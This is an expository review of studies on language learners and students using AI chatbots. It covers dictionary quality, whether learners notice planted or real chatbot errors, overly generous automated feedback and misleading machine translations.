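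Longman was the only dictionary in the first Polish experiment and the weakest tool in the second. The chatbot's lead might have been much smaller against COBUILD, which matched ChatGPT in Dziemianko's test of understanding.

### What the experiments did not test

Nearly all these participants were university students who already knew English well. Beginners might gain more from a chatbot, because it can explain a word in their own language and at their level, but they might find it harder to notice when the explanation makes no sense.

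The vocabulary experiments also tested only English. The test sentences in the Polish and Chinese experiments came mostly from well-known learner's dictionaries, so the models may have learned from the same entries. ChatGPT-3.5 still made mistakes translating into Polish, and smaller languages would probably be harder. The leading models of late 2026 are far better at Polish and would probably do better on the phrasal verbs.

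None of the experiments measured whether learners noticed wrong answers. When students scored 87%, ChatGPT may have been wrong about 13% of the words and the students believed it every time, or it may have been wrong about 26% and the students corrected half of its mistakes. Less advanced students might do just as well with the same chatbot in the first case, but they would probably do worse in the second because they would catch fewer mistakes.

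### How lexicographers rate AI-written entries

Lexicographers have tested how well chatbots write dictionary entries. They tend to praise the definitions but criticise how chatbots divide a word into senses. In a 2023 study that Frankenberg-Garcia describes, Lew had ChatGPT-3.5 write entries for 15 verbs in the style of the COBUILD dictionary. Four experts then compared these with the published entries without knowing which were which. They found ChatGPT's definitions promising but saw problems in other parts of its entries.

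In *The end of lexicography?*, Jakubíček and Rundell had ChatGPT-3.5 write entries for 99 English words and expressions in 2023. It defined technical terms such as *carbon cycle* especially well, and it labelled an old word for people of mixed race as now offensive. But for *climate* it listed six versions of the same sense, about the weather, and left out the sense in *a climate of fear*. Many of its example sentences were dull or unnatural, such as "The commander commanded his troops to march forward".

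Jakubíček and Rundell also asked, in Czech, for an entry for the noun *stát*, which means "state" as in a country. Both ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added the sense "condition", as in *a good state of repair*, which the English word has but the Czech noun lacks. A learner of Czech who knows English would find the mistake easy to believe.

The entries also varied between requests. In *Exploring the Capabilities of ChatGPT for Lexicographical Purposes*, Phoodai and Rikk asked ChatGPT for dictionary information about *time*. It listed about 20 senses and arranged its answer differently each time they repeated the request.

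*The Potential of ChatGPT in the Development of the Thesaurus* (Arhar Holdt, Gapsa and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with lexicographers working on Slovene, which has about two million speakers. GPT-4 received automatically collected lists of possible synonyms and had to reject the unsuitable ones and match the rest to the right senses of each word. It made the same decisions as the lexicographers in 41.9% of 246 entries. It tended to accept synonyms that the lexicographers had rejected, and in 14.6% of entries it put a synonym under a different sense than they had.

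The figure of 41.9% understates how often ChatGPT agreed with the lexicographers on individual decisions, because one different decision is enough to stop an entry from matching. If each entry needed six independent decisions, for example, ChatGPT could agree with the lexicographers on about 87% of them and still match only 42% of the entries. The lexicographers' decisions were also the standard, so every disagreement counted against ChatGPT, even where another lexicographer might have agreed with it.

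Arhar Holdt and colleagues also had ChatGPT write complete entries for 116 Slovene words. The entries covered all the senses of 57% of the words, and 19% of the entries got the top score from both evaluators. The most common problems were splitting one sense into several and missing figurative meanings. Missing senses matter more to learners, who can often work out a word's literal meaning but need help with the figurative one.

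Experts' ratings of a chatbot's dictionary entries don't directly predict how well it will answer learners' questions. They are a better guide when a learner asks about a word on its own than when the learner asks about it in a phrase. Someone who asks about *a climate of fear* doesn't need a list of senses, and a chatbot that leaves the figurative sense of *climate* out of an entry may still explain it correctly when given the phrase.

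### Do learners still need edited dictionaries?

In a February 2023 talk called "The end of lexicography, welcome to the machine", the lexicographers Gilles-Maurice de Schryver and David Joffe argued that ChatGPT could already take over all of a dictionary maker's tasks. Jakubíček and Rundell conducted their study partly in response to that claim, and concluded that ChatGPT could not yet replace lexicographers.

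Some of Jakubíček and Rundell's objections concern the faults of ChatGPT-3.5, which newer models have at least partly overcome. Their objection about evidence is more lasting. Modern lexicographers work from a corpus, a large searchable collection of real texts. When a program suggests a meaning for a word, they can check the sentences behind the suggestion. ChatGPT gave Jakubíček and Rundell no such sentences, and nobody could tell whether a person had ever written or said its examples. Chatbots that search the web can now link to real uses of a word, but a few search results don't show which uses are typical, as a corpus does.

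They also objected that ChatGPT had learned the form of an entry from existing dictionaries, and probably not from the best or newest ones. This would explain why some of its definitions began with old-fashioned formulas such as "the act or process of". If people stop paying for dictionaries because chatbots are good enough, publishers will produce fewer new entries for chatbots to learn from. This may matter little for English, which has plenty of other text, but it may matter more for languages in which a dictionary is one of the few detailed sources.

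People who think learners can do without edited dictionaries can cite learners' own results. Lew and colleagues call ChatGPT a viable alternative for understanding and writing English, although they expect dictionaries to last longer in smaller languages. A dictionary entry can meet every professional standard and still fail a reader who gives up before reaching the sense they need.

AI can also make dictionaries easier to use. Reverso, an English dictionary made with language models, shows definitions in a small window when a reader clicks on a word. Frankenberg-Garcia found the right meaning in Reverso for 37 of the 39 words and phrases, compared with 36 in the Oxford dictionary and 33 in Merriam-Webster. Reverso's definitions averaged 6.6 words, about half the length of those in the other two dictionaries, and used fewer difficult words. In a separate test by Frankenberg-Garcia and Rees,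 Spanish students found the right meaning more than 80% of the time with both Reverso and an Oxford learner's dictionary, but finished faster with Reverso.

Language models helped to write Reverso, but unlike a chatbot's replies, its entries are open for anyone to inspect and correct. Arhar Holdt and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which ChatGPT speeds up the work and lexicographers check and refine the results. Jakubíček and Rundell also want lexicographers to edit what machines draft, but with tools that let them see the evidence. Dictionaries would still need editors under both proposals, but the editors would spend less of their time writing.

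Many students already use both. In a 2025 survey of 225 students in Poland, which Frankenberg-Garcia summarises, dictionaries remained popular and most students considered them more reliable, but using ChatGPT for help with language had become common because it was fast. The researchers in the first Polish experiment marked the understanding task using acceptable translations from two online dictionaries, so even the evidence for ChatGPT's advantage depends on dictionaries compiled by people.

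## Do learners notice errors in a subject that is new to them?

Learners usually miss a chatbot's errors when a subject is new to them, even if they have a textbook open and can earn money by finding mistakes. In the main experiment on this question, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Students do much better when researchers ask them to judge answers in a subject they have already studied. Knowledge explains part of the difference, but people also have to suspect an error and make the effort to look for it.

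### An experiment with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic each person was studying. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site similar to the online course platform Coursera and could ask the chatbot for help at any time.

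They could also check its replies at any time by reading an online textbook or searching the web. Every reply had a button under it for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage people to use it.

Participants had on average only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Missed errors also reduced participants' self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed at a task. Learners who trust a wrong explanation and then get the problem wrong may well blame themselves.

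The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning the researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random. The groups may therefore have differed in other ways, although a gap of at least 30 percentage points would be hard to explain by such differences alone. The 15% figure also leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't show how well participants could tell right replies from wrong ones.

### Why learners missed the errors

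Many participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with something they already believed. For example, a chatbot might say that the median is the most common value in a set of numbers, which is the mode. Someone who remembers that the median is the middle value will notice the conflict and may look it up, but someone who has never heard of the median, or has always confused it with the mode, has no reason to check.

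Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when they were new to the topic. Participants who trusted it less correctly reported its errors more often. *The Decision to Verify* found a similar pattern among people searching for information. People who trusted chatbots more gave less accurate final answers when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, but more accurate ones when it was right. Telling learners to be more suspicious would therefore lead them to get some answers wrong when the chatbot was right.

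Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts*, argue that experts expect familiar material to feel easy, so they take it as a warning when something feels harder or stranger than it should. Novices expect the whole subject to feel difficult, so they don't take the same feeling as a warning. A smooth explanation may even convince them that they understand more than they do. The article is a commentary without new data, but its argument would explain why a novice can read a wrong reply carefully and still not doubt it.

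Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less statistics had larger drops in their practice scores when they encountered errors. Non-native speakers might have blamed their own English when a reply confused them, but the difference between men and women has no obvious explanation in the results. Splitting 177 people by several characteristics leaves fairly small groups, so other researchers would need to repeat these comparisons before anyone relied on them.

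Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students until they know the basics. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether shorter or more tentative replies help.

### Noticing an error without reporting it

A learner can notice an error and still not press the button, perhaps because they are unsure or want to get on with the problem. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students and their tutors, participants who noticed a tutor's mistake usually explained it away or played it down. One student, asked what a piece of code did, wrote that it copied only the text from a list. It actually copied everything except the text, but the AI tutor accepted the answer. The student realised this only after the tutor showed some model answers, and called the mistake "expected".

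The practice scores in Li's experiment give a rough idea of how many people noticed errors without reporting them. If everyone who noticed an error scored 63%, like the group that saw no errors, and everyone who believed it scored zero, an average of 27.5% would mean that about 44% of people had noticed. People who believed an error probably still got some problems right, so the share who noticed was probably smaller.

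This estimate would be too low if many people recognised that a reply was wrong but could not work out the right answer. Still, it suggests that most participants did not notice the errors, and Li and colleagues concluded the same. The true detection rate may have been two or three times the reporting rate, but it was probably not close to 100%.

### Students who had to judge every answer

Engineering students did far better in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). The 38 students, all from one university, had taken or were taking courses in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each judged whether four solutions by GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice problems were correct. Two were wrong. GPT-5.1 produced these errors itself, and made them repeatedly when the researchers gave it the same problems 100 times.

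The students rejected wrong solutions in 70 of 76 cases (92%). They also rejected correct solutions in 16 of 76 cases (21%). Several students who accepted a wrong solution reported high confidence.

The gap between 92% and 15% does not measure the value of knowing the subject, because the two groups had different tasks. The engineering students had to judge every solution, and half the solutions were wrong, so someone who rejected solutions at random would have caught about half the errors. Li's participants were trying to learn statistics and had to stop to report a problem.

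The engineering students' level of suspicion would also cause problems in everyday use. If ten out of 1,000 answers were wrong, someone with the students' detection and false-alarm rates would catch about nine of the errors but reject 208 correct answers.

Students judged fewer of the four solutions correctly if they used AI more often. However, 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions, so this result doesn't show that frequent users miss more errors. In Li's experiment, by contrast, people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors.

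An earlier study had found that physics students struggled to judge answers on harder material. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), 102 first- and second-year students rated several answers to each of three questions. The researchers told the students that ChatGPT had written all the answers, but they had written one answer to each question themselves. All of ChatGPT's answers were flawed. The students rated the researchers' answer as the most accurate for the easy and medium questions, but not for the hardest one, which was about fluid dynamics. They saw little difference in the quality of the writing.

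In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) had 27 students with a background in physics solve physics problems with ChatGPT. Nearly half of all the students' solutions were incorrect ones that they believed were correct. This figure partly reflects how often ChatGPT got physics problems wrong in 2023.

### Feedback that approves a mistake

Learners also ask whether their own work is right. If the feedback wrongly approves a mistake, they have little reason to look at it again. Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues studied this in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives* (2024), with American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) writing essays about roller coaster physics. PyrEval, a marking program that is not a chatbot, checked each essay for six important ideas. It then gave the student a chart with a green tick for each idea it had found and an orange question mark for each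 one it had not.

The students knew that the feedback might be wrong, and the chart showed how accurate PyrEval was likely to be on each idea. The researchers examined the first and revised essays of 60 students. Of PyrEval's 360 judgements about the first essays, 91 were wrong.

In 67 of these cases, PyrEval marked an idea as present when it was missing from the essay, and students revised that part 15 times (22%). In the other 24 cases, it marked an idea as missing when it was there, and students revised their essays 22 times (92%).

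These percentages measure revisions, not how often students noticed errors in the feedback. A student who rewrites a correct passage because a chart says something is missing has probably believed the chart. The students seem to have mostly followed the feedback whether it was too harsh or too generous, but following it did more harm when it was too generous. Adding an idea twice wastes a few minutes, but a student who sees a missing idea marked as present may never learn that it is missing.

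*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that an earlier study led by Li found that students have more trouble detecting feedback that marks a wrong answer as right, and that such feedback harms their learning.

Chatbots still make this kind of error in classrooms. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children talked to Google's Gemini while it watched them work in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. The researchers classified 1,170 of Gemini's replies in class. Gemini should have pointed out a mistake in 555 of them, but it missed the mistake in 371, or two-thirds. It told one child that some blocks were now nested correctly when they were not. It made the opposite error, pointing out a mistake that did not exist, in only 48 replies.

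In a smaller pilot, Gemini missed the mistake in only eight of 45 such replies, so the rate evidently depends a lot on the setting. Children using Scratch can also run their program to see whether the cat on the screen does what they wanted, while a student who gets feedback on a written explanation has no equivalent test.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and found errors even though the researchers had given the model the correct answers. Many were single wrong words or mistranslations, but some feedback explained statistical concepts incorrectly. The paper warns that students could pick up misconceptions from these explanations without noticing.

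### Unable to check, or not trying?

A learner who misses an error in statistics may lack the knowledge to catch it, or may simply not have checked. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) helps separate these explanations because its puzzles require little specialist knowledge. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

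In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven such puzzles, mostly with the option of asking a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they asked and it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time.

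The table shows the results of the first and third experiments. The three middle columns give the share of puzzles that people solved correctly, including those on which they could ask the chatbot but chose not to. The last column covers only puzzles on which they asked it.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
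| Third, without pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

In the first experiment, people answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly without the chatbot and 31.5% when its advice was wrong. Access to the chatbot and the timing of its errors were random, so the wrong advice must have made people miss nearly a third of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right. They could have solved these puzzles but accepted the chatbot's answer instead, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although about half of its advice was wrong.

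In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, about twice as often as the other participants. Much of the usual failure to reject wrong advice therefore came from not trying, but even these participants followed it in most cases.

Pay and feedback also made people better at solving the puzzles alone, which may explain much of the increase in rejections. Wrong advice still made them miss about 29% of the answers they would have got right alone, compared with 28% for people without pay or feedback. Both percentages are rough, because each person in the third experiment solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effects of pay and feedback. Outside a laboratory, few people find out straight away that their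 chatbot has misled them.

A time limit did not clearly make people more likely to follow wrong advice. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed it 72.3% of the time when they asked for advice, and people without a time limit followed it 74.6% of the time. The time limit did reduce the number of puzzles people solved.

Li's participants probably had both problems. They had a reason to look for errors and a textbook to check against, so ignorance alone did not prevent them from finding the right answer. But checking an unfamiliar point of statistics requires finding the right page and understanding it, which takes more work than redoing the short sum in a puzzle. Someone who does not suspect an error has little reason to do this for every reply.

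Accepting answers without checking can also be sensible, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that it may be the best policy when the system is more accurate than you are. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people who deferred to it were often wrong too. Deferring would do much less harm with a chatbot that was wrong once in 100 answers.

### How common are such errors in real lessons?

Real errors can be far rarer than the planted ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors reviewed messages that Google's LearnLM had drafted for students. The tutors found factual inaccuracies in five of 3,617 drafts, or about 0.1%. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. Another contained the Chinese word for "triangle" in an English sentence. A student would easily notice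 the Chinese word, and might well notice the wrong factor.

Errors were much more common when the University of Wollongong tested a chatbot called SmartTest with law students. When students answered questions about legal scenarios, 40% to 54% of the conversations contained at least one piece of wrong or misleading feedback. With simpler short-answer questions, the share was 6% to 27%.

The Wollongong figures count whole conversations, while the UK figure counts single messages, which makes the gap look larger than it is. If each conversation had ten messages and errors were spread evenly, an error rate of 47% per conversation would mean that about 6% of messages were wrong, still more than 40 times the UK rate. Differences in subject, model and type of question could all have contributed to the remaining gap.

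The harm to learners therefore depends heavily on how often they encounter errors. In Li's experiment, the groups' practice scores differed by about 35 percentage points. If a learner encountered errors like these on one problem in 100, and each error affected only that problem, their average score would fall by about a third of a percentage point. At one problem in ten, it would fall by 3.5 points. A chatbot whose other explanations are good could easily make up for the first loss, and might make up for the second.

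The reporting rate also probably differs in everyday use. Few people have a bonus to encourage them, so they should be less likely to look for errors. But a student preparing for an exam may care more about getting the right answer than a study volunteer does. The planted errors were specific mistakes about the topic, which are probably harder to spot than a stray Chinese word.

### Does a wrong answer stick?

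Very little is known about whether learners still believe a chatbot's error days or weeks later. The practice scores in Li's experiment come from problems that people solved while using the chatbot, so they show immediate harm but not how long it lasts.

In one experiment, learners improved even when all their feedback was wrong. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 people to four groups. Three groups received AI feedback on 12 maths problems, which was always right for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The fourth group received no feedback. The groups whose feedback was always right or always wrong both improved significantly between identical tests before and after the lesson, and both improved more than the group without feedback. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve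 significantly.

People whose feedback was always wrong spent longer on the problems and were more confused than those without feedback. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. Those who already knew more maths were better at recognising bad feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that people noticed the errors and learned by thinking harder about the problems.

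Learners can easily become suspicious when errors are constant. Someone who catches only 15% of errors has an 86% chance of noticing at least one out of 12, and may then doubt the rest. A learner who sees a single error among many good answers gets no such warning. The experiment shows that wrong feedback does not always harm learning, but its results may not apply to a chatbot that is nearly always right.

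Dey and colleagues looked for a link between false ticks and later test scores. Students who left more of the missing ideas unaddressed tended to score lower on a physics test at the end of the unit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The necessary data were available for only 34 students, who had also done other activities on the same topic, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

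Another experiment suggests that a chatbot's answers can influence people for at least an hour. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) gave master's students at a German university multiple-choice tests on two courses. Some saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations during their first attempt, but not when they repeated the test after a break of about an hour. In a course on data visualisation, the ten students who had seen GPT-4o's answers still gave the same answers as GPT-4o 79.5% of the time on the second attempt, compared with 65.0% for 15 students who had never seen them.

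This comparison can't show whether GPT-4o's errors persisted, because GPT-4o scored 90% on the test and most of the answers students remembered from it would have been right. The students may also have remembered their own earlier choices rather than GPT-4o's explanations. Seeing GPT-4o's answers had no statistically significant effect on scores in either course. The researchers did not report how many of its errors students detected.

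In the computer vision course, students who worked without the chatbot scored between 91% and 95% on their first attempt, while GPT-4o scored 84%. The nine students who saw its answers scored 86%, so its mistakes may have misled some of them. With groups this small, the gap could also be due to chance.

Learners remember some of what chatbots tell them. In Chen's vocabulary experiment, students who had used Kimi kept about 71% of their collocation scores after a week. If people remember wrong answers as well as right ones, many errors would last at least that long. To find out, researchers would have to plant an error, record who accepted it and test the same people weeks later without the chatbot. They would also need to know who had come across the right answer in the meantime, because a mistake does much less harm if the next lecture corrects it than if it lasts until the exam.

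## Can people judge answers about a language they do not know well?

People mostly cannot judge answers about a language they do not know well. In the main experiment on translation, people who knew some Spanish noticed English translations that read badly but missed fluent ones that changed the meaning. Learners reject many of the comments that software makes on their writing, but an eye-tracking study found no reliable sign that they rejected wrong comments more often than right ones. In languages with few readers, machine-made mistakes have also reached books and encyclopedias that a learner might use to check a chatbot.

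### Fluency errors and adequacy errors

A statistics student who doubts an answer can sometimes work through the problem again, but questions about usage depend on experience of the language. Both *strong tea* and *powerful tea* are grammatical and understandable, but native English speakers know to say the first because they have heard it all their lives and have never heard the second. A learner who asks a chatbot whether a phrase sounds natural lacks that experience and, without a corpus to search, has nothing to compare the reply with.

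Researchers judge machine translations on fluency, which is how well formed a translation is in its own language, and adequacy, which is how much of the original's meaning it keeps. A translation can read well even when an adequacy error has changed its meaning.

An English speaker who doesn't know Spanish can judge whether an English translation of a Spanish message is fluent, but not whether it conveys the original meaning. When they ask a chatbot to translate an English message into Spanish, they can't judge either. For example, they would probably accept *estoy excitado* for "I'm excited" because it looks like the English, but many Spanish speakers would take it to mean "I'm sexually aroused."

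Fluency errors are therefore a useful warning to readers, but language models now make few of them in major languages. People also seem to react more strongly to fluency errors than to errors in meaning. In a 2018 pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat, awkward translations reduced people's trust in a system more than translations with the wrong meaning did.

People do not always notice a mistranslation, even when they are chatting with the person who wrote the original message. In *Understanding and Being Understood*, Robertson and Díaz had pairs of people act out 19 text chats through Google Translate, for example as a tenant and a landlord arguing about repairs. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. Both marked any message that confused them, and the researchers later showed them the original messages.

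Several participants learned only then that they had misunderstood part of the conversation, usually because the translation was fluent and made sense in context. Such cases were rare, and the software dates from 2022 or earlier. Still, these people could have asked what the other person meant, and didn't because nothing seemed wrong. When translations were awkward, people couldn't tell whether a strange or rude message came from the software or the other person.

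### An experiment with museum visitors

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Participants helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost in the museum. In four short Spanish messages, each with an English translation, she described where she had been.

One message was *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages"). Some participants saw the translation "Write letters and signs of many languages". They had to choose between a picture of a floor covered in characters from many languages and a picture of green sticky notes on which visitors had written their favourite foreign words. The picture of the floor was correct, but anyone who relied on the translation would choose the notes.

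For each message, participants rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose a picture, and rated their confidence in the choice. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The first and last translations were always right, and the two in the middle were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one of three types of error:

- Fluency errors, such as "the white speakers hanging from the aol" (the tree) or "the children's bros" (books), which did not point to the wrong picture.
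- Harmless adequacy errors, which changed the meaning but did not point to the wrong picture either.
- Misleading adequacy errors, which fitted the wrong picture better than the right one.

The mistranslation "write letters" appeared as both a harmless and a misleading error. In the harmless version, the researchers replaced the sticky notes with a picture of a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen, which fitted the translation less well. So the same mistranslation can be harmful or harmless, depending on what the reader has to decide.

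The table shows how the results varied with participants' own ratings of their Spanish. "Noticed" means that a group rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones.

| Spanish | People | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Misleading errors led to more wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

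These results compare average ratings, so they don't give a detection rate. Some people who knew a little Spanish may have caught adequacy errors, but too few to clearly lower the group's ratings.

The paper's main estimate implies that the misleading errors cut the odds of choosing the right picture to about a ninth. Someone who would choose correctly nine times out of ten with a good translation would then do so about half the time. However, confidence did not differ significantly between types of error, and people misled by the translation felt about as sure of their choice as people who had read a correct translation.

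The "some Spanish" group made up 78% of the sample and could have included both people who remembered a few phrases from school and people who could hold a conversation. The experiment therefore can't show how much Spanish a person needs to notice changed meanings. The researchers didn't test anyone's Spanish either, and people who overrate their ability may also be the ones who trust a wrong reading.

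A little knowledge may even have made some errors more convincing. The researchers paired *Vi una historia cobrar vida* ("I saw a story come to life") with the translation "I saw history come to life". *Historia* can mean "history" or "story", so the translation would have looked right to a learner who knew only the first meaning. The same could have happened with *varias pantallas chicas* ("several small screens"), which became "several girls in glasses", because many beginners first learn *chica* as the word for "girl".

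Some of the harmless adequacy errors were also very slight. One translation, "I listened to the babbles of a little baby", left out only that the baby was a girl, so rating it as correct was barely a mistake.

Native English speakers had caught the fluency errors in a preliminary test by reading the English alone, so it is more surprising that people without Spanish did not notice them. Perhaps they assumed "aol" was a term they didn't know. But the 63 people were divided among three types of error, so only about 21 would have seen fluency errors, and the study could have missed a real difference.

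The group with high proficiency was even smaller, with about 12 people per type of error. The evidence that they noticed every type is fairly convincing, because a difference has to be large to be significant in such a small group. There is weaker evidence that misleading errors did not affect their choices, since a moderate effect could easily go undetected with 12 people making two choices each.

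#### Noticing an error and recovering from it

A careful reader who knew no Spanish could have noticed that something was wrong with "Write letters and signs of many languages", because it is an instruction and the messages were supposed to describe where the woman had been. That reader could still have chosen the sticky notes, because noticing the problem doesn't show what the Spanish meant.

Xiao and colleagues also asked participants how they had judged the translations. People who knew more Spanish mostly relied on that knowledge. Participants who had seen misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, presumably because they had just found out they had chosen the wrong picture. According to the paper, this comparison did not help people who did not know Spanish well.

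The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Participants described their strategy only at the end, so some may have started comparing the texts after their second wrong choice, when the only translation left was correct. The experiment therefore can't show how well they would have done by comparing the texts from the start.

The paper concludes that people without good Spanish relied on faulty translations because they had no other way to decide, not because they were sure the translations were right. This is plausible, but the task also left them little choice, since they had to pick a picture and could not consult a dictionary or ask the woman what she meant. In real life, someone who receives a puzzling message can often wait, ask a friend or write back.

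After the task, participants rated how willing they would be to use the translator again, on a scale of one to five. The average was 2.81 for people who had seen fluency errors, 2.90 for misleading adequacy errors and 3.00 for harmless adequacy errors. The differences are small, but people who had seen harmless adequacy errors were significantly more willing to use the system again than either of the other groups. Readers who don't notice an error and aren't harmed by it have no reason to become more careful, although the next error of the same kind may matter.

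The experiment differed from everyday use in several ways. Half the translations were wrong, far more than a current chatbot would get wrong in Spanish, and the researchers produced some of the errors by deliberately altering the Spanish before translating it. The participants' answers also had no consequences. Museum visitors who volunteer for a study about language may read more carefully than most people. If so, other users would miss more errors.

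### Do learners filter corrections to their own writing?

Learners are better able to judge a chatbot's corrections to something they wrote, because they know what they meant. They may notice if a correction changes their meaning, but they usually can't tell whether it has replaced a natural phrase with another natural one or with an unnatural one.

More advanced learners seem to choose more carefully among corrections. Li, Wang and Daems (2026) studied 83 Chinese learners of English who used AI feedback to revise translations. Stronger and weaker students both acted on the feedback, but the stronger ones were more selective. The revised translations were significantly better, and the weaker students improved most, probably because they had more to correct.

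Students who took up more of the suggestions also improved more, so most of the suggestions were probably good. If so, a student who rejected many of them would have missed useful changes. Stronger students may have been selective because they recognised bad suggestions, or because they preferred their own wording. The share of suggestions they accepted doesn't show which.

Suppose a chatbot makes 20 comments on an essay and two are wrong. A student who rejects only those two has turned down 10% of the comments. Another who rejects eight good comments and accepts both wrong ones has turned down 40%. The second student appears more critical but ends up with a worse essay.

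*L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback* (Ziqi, Xinhua and colleagues, 2026) found that students disputed or ignored about 38% of ChatGPT's comments on their English essays. The 45 students were studying computer science in Macao, and their English was at least lower-intermediate (B1). In April 2023, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 for feedback on 250-word essays about whether AI might replace human workers. The researchers recorded how the students responded to each of the 357 comments, but not whether the comments were right, so the 38% doesn't show how well the students judged them.

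| Subject of comment | Comments | Accepted | Disputed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 135 | 68.1% | 15.6% | 16.3% |
| Content | 222 | 58.6% | 25.7% | 15.8% |
| All | 357 | 62.2% | 21.8% | 16.0% |

Students disputed comments on content more often than comments on language. They had already discussed the topic in an ethics course, so they may have felt qualified to defend their arguments but not their grammar. Comments on content are also more often a matter of opinion, so students might have disputed them more even if they knew the language as well as the topic.

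Students' reasons for rejecting a suggestion may have little to do with its accuracy. One agreed that the essay needed more detail, but adding it would have exceeded the word limit. Another didn't understand which verb to replace. Several complained that ChatGPT made too many suggestions at once or repeated itself. In about two-thirds of the cases where students called a comment useless, their reason was that ChatGPT had misunderstood what they wanted to express.

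Some students did catch ChatGPT's mistakes. One noticed that it had recommended a sentence already in the essay. But only about a tenth of the complaints about usefulness were about comments that were irrelevant or pointed out nonexistent mistakes. And a student can identify these errors without knowing much English, by comparing the comment with the essay.

The researchers had told the students that they could argue with ChatGPT and required them to respond in writing to every comment. Students working alone without these instructions would probably dispute fewer comments.

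#### Wrong comments and right ones

To find out whether learners filter feedback well, researchers have to judge each comment and then see what the learner does with it. *L2 learners' engagement with automated feedback* (Liu and Yu, 2022) did this with Write & Improve, an older marking program from Cambridge that is not a chatbot. The study tracked the eyes of 24 Chinese students of English, at levels B1 to C1, as they spent 30 minutes revising each of two essays. The students could not use a dictionary or a phone.

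The program gave three kinds of feedback. It suggested a correction, marked a word as wrong without offering a replacement, or shaded a weak sentence without explaining the problem. The first four columns of the table come from the study. The last column combines them to estimate how many of the comments students acted on were wrong. This estimate is approximate because the study averages individual students' percentages.

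| Feedback | Share of comments that were wrong | Wrong comments not acted on | Right comments not acted on | Wrong among those acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested correction | 17% | 19% | 6% | 15% |
| Marked word | 45% | 36% | 25% | 41% |
| Shaded sentence | 6% | 31% | 28% | 6% |

Students rejected wrong comments a little more often than right ones in all three rows, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even if the differences are real, the students' choices removed few errors. Of the suggested corrections, 17% were wrong before the students chose among them, and about 15% of the ones they kept were wrong.

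The experiment had only 24 students, so it could have missed a modest ability to filter feedback. A 2021 study by Guo and colleagues, which Liu and Yu cite, found that learners were more likely to accept accurate comments from Grammarly, a writing program. The two results are compatible if learners can filter feedback only weakly.

The students also looked at wrong comments for longer, averaging 29 seconds on each word the program had marked wrongly and 19 seconds on each word it had marked correctly. This difference was not significant either, but interviews with the students suggest that doubt accounted for some of the extra time.

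For example, the program objected to *according to*, which two human markers considered acceptable. Students said they were unsure about this comment because their teachers had never corrected the phrase, but all but two students changed it anyway. Some altered the spelling and others wrote *based on* or *as shown in*, but none of the changes improved the text. One student chose *based on* because it felt safer, without knowing whether it differed from *according to*.

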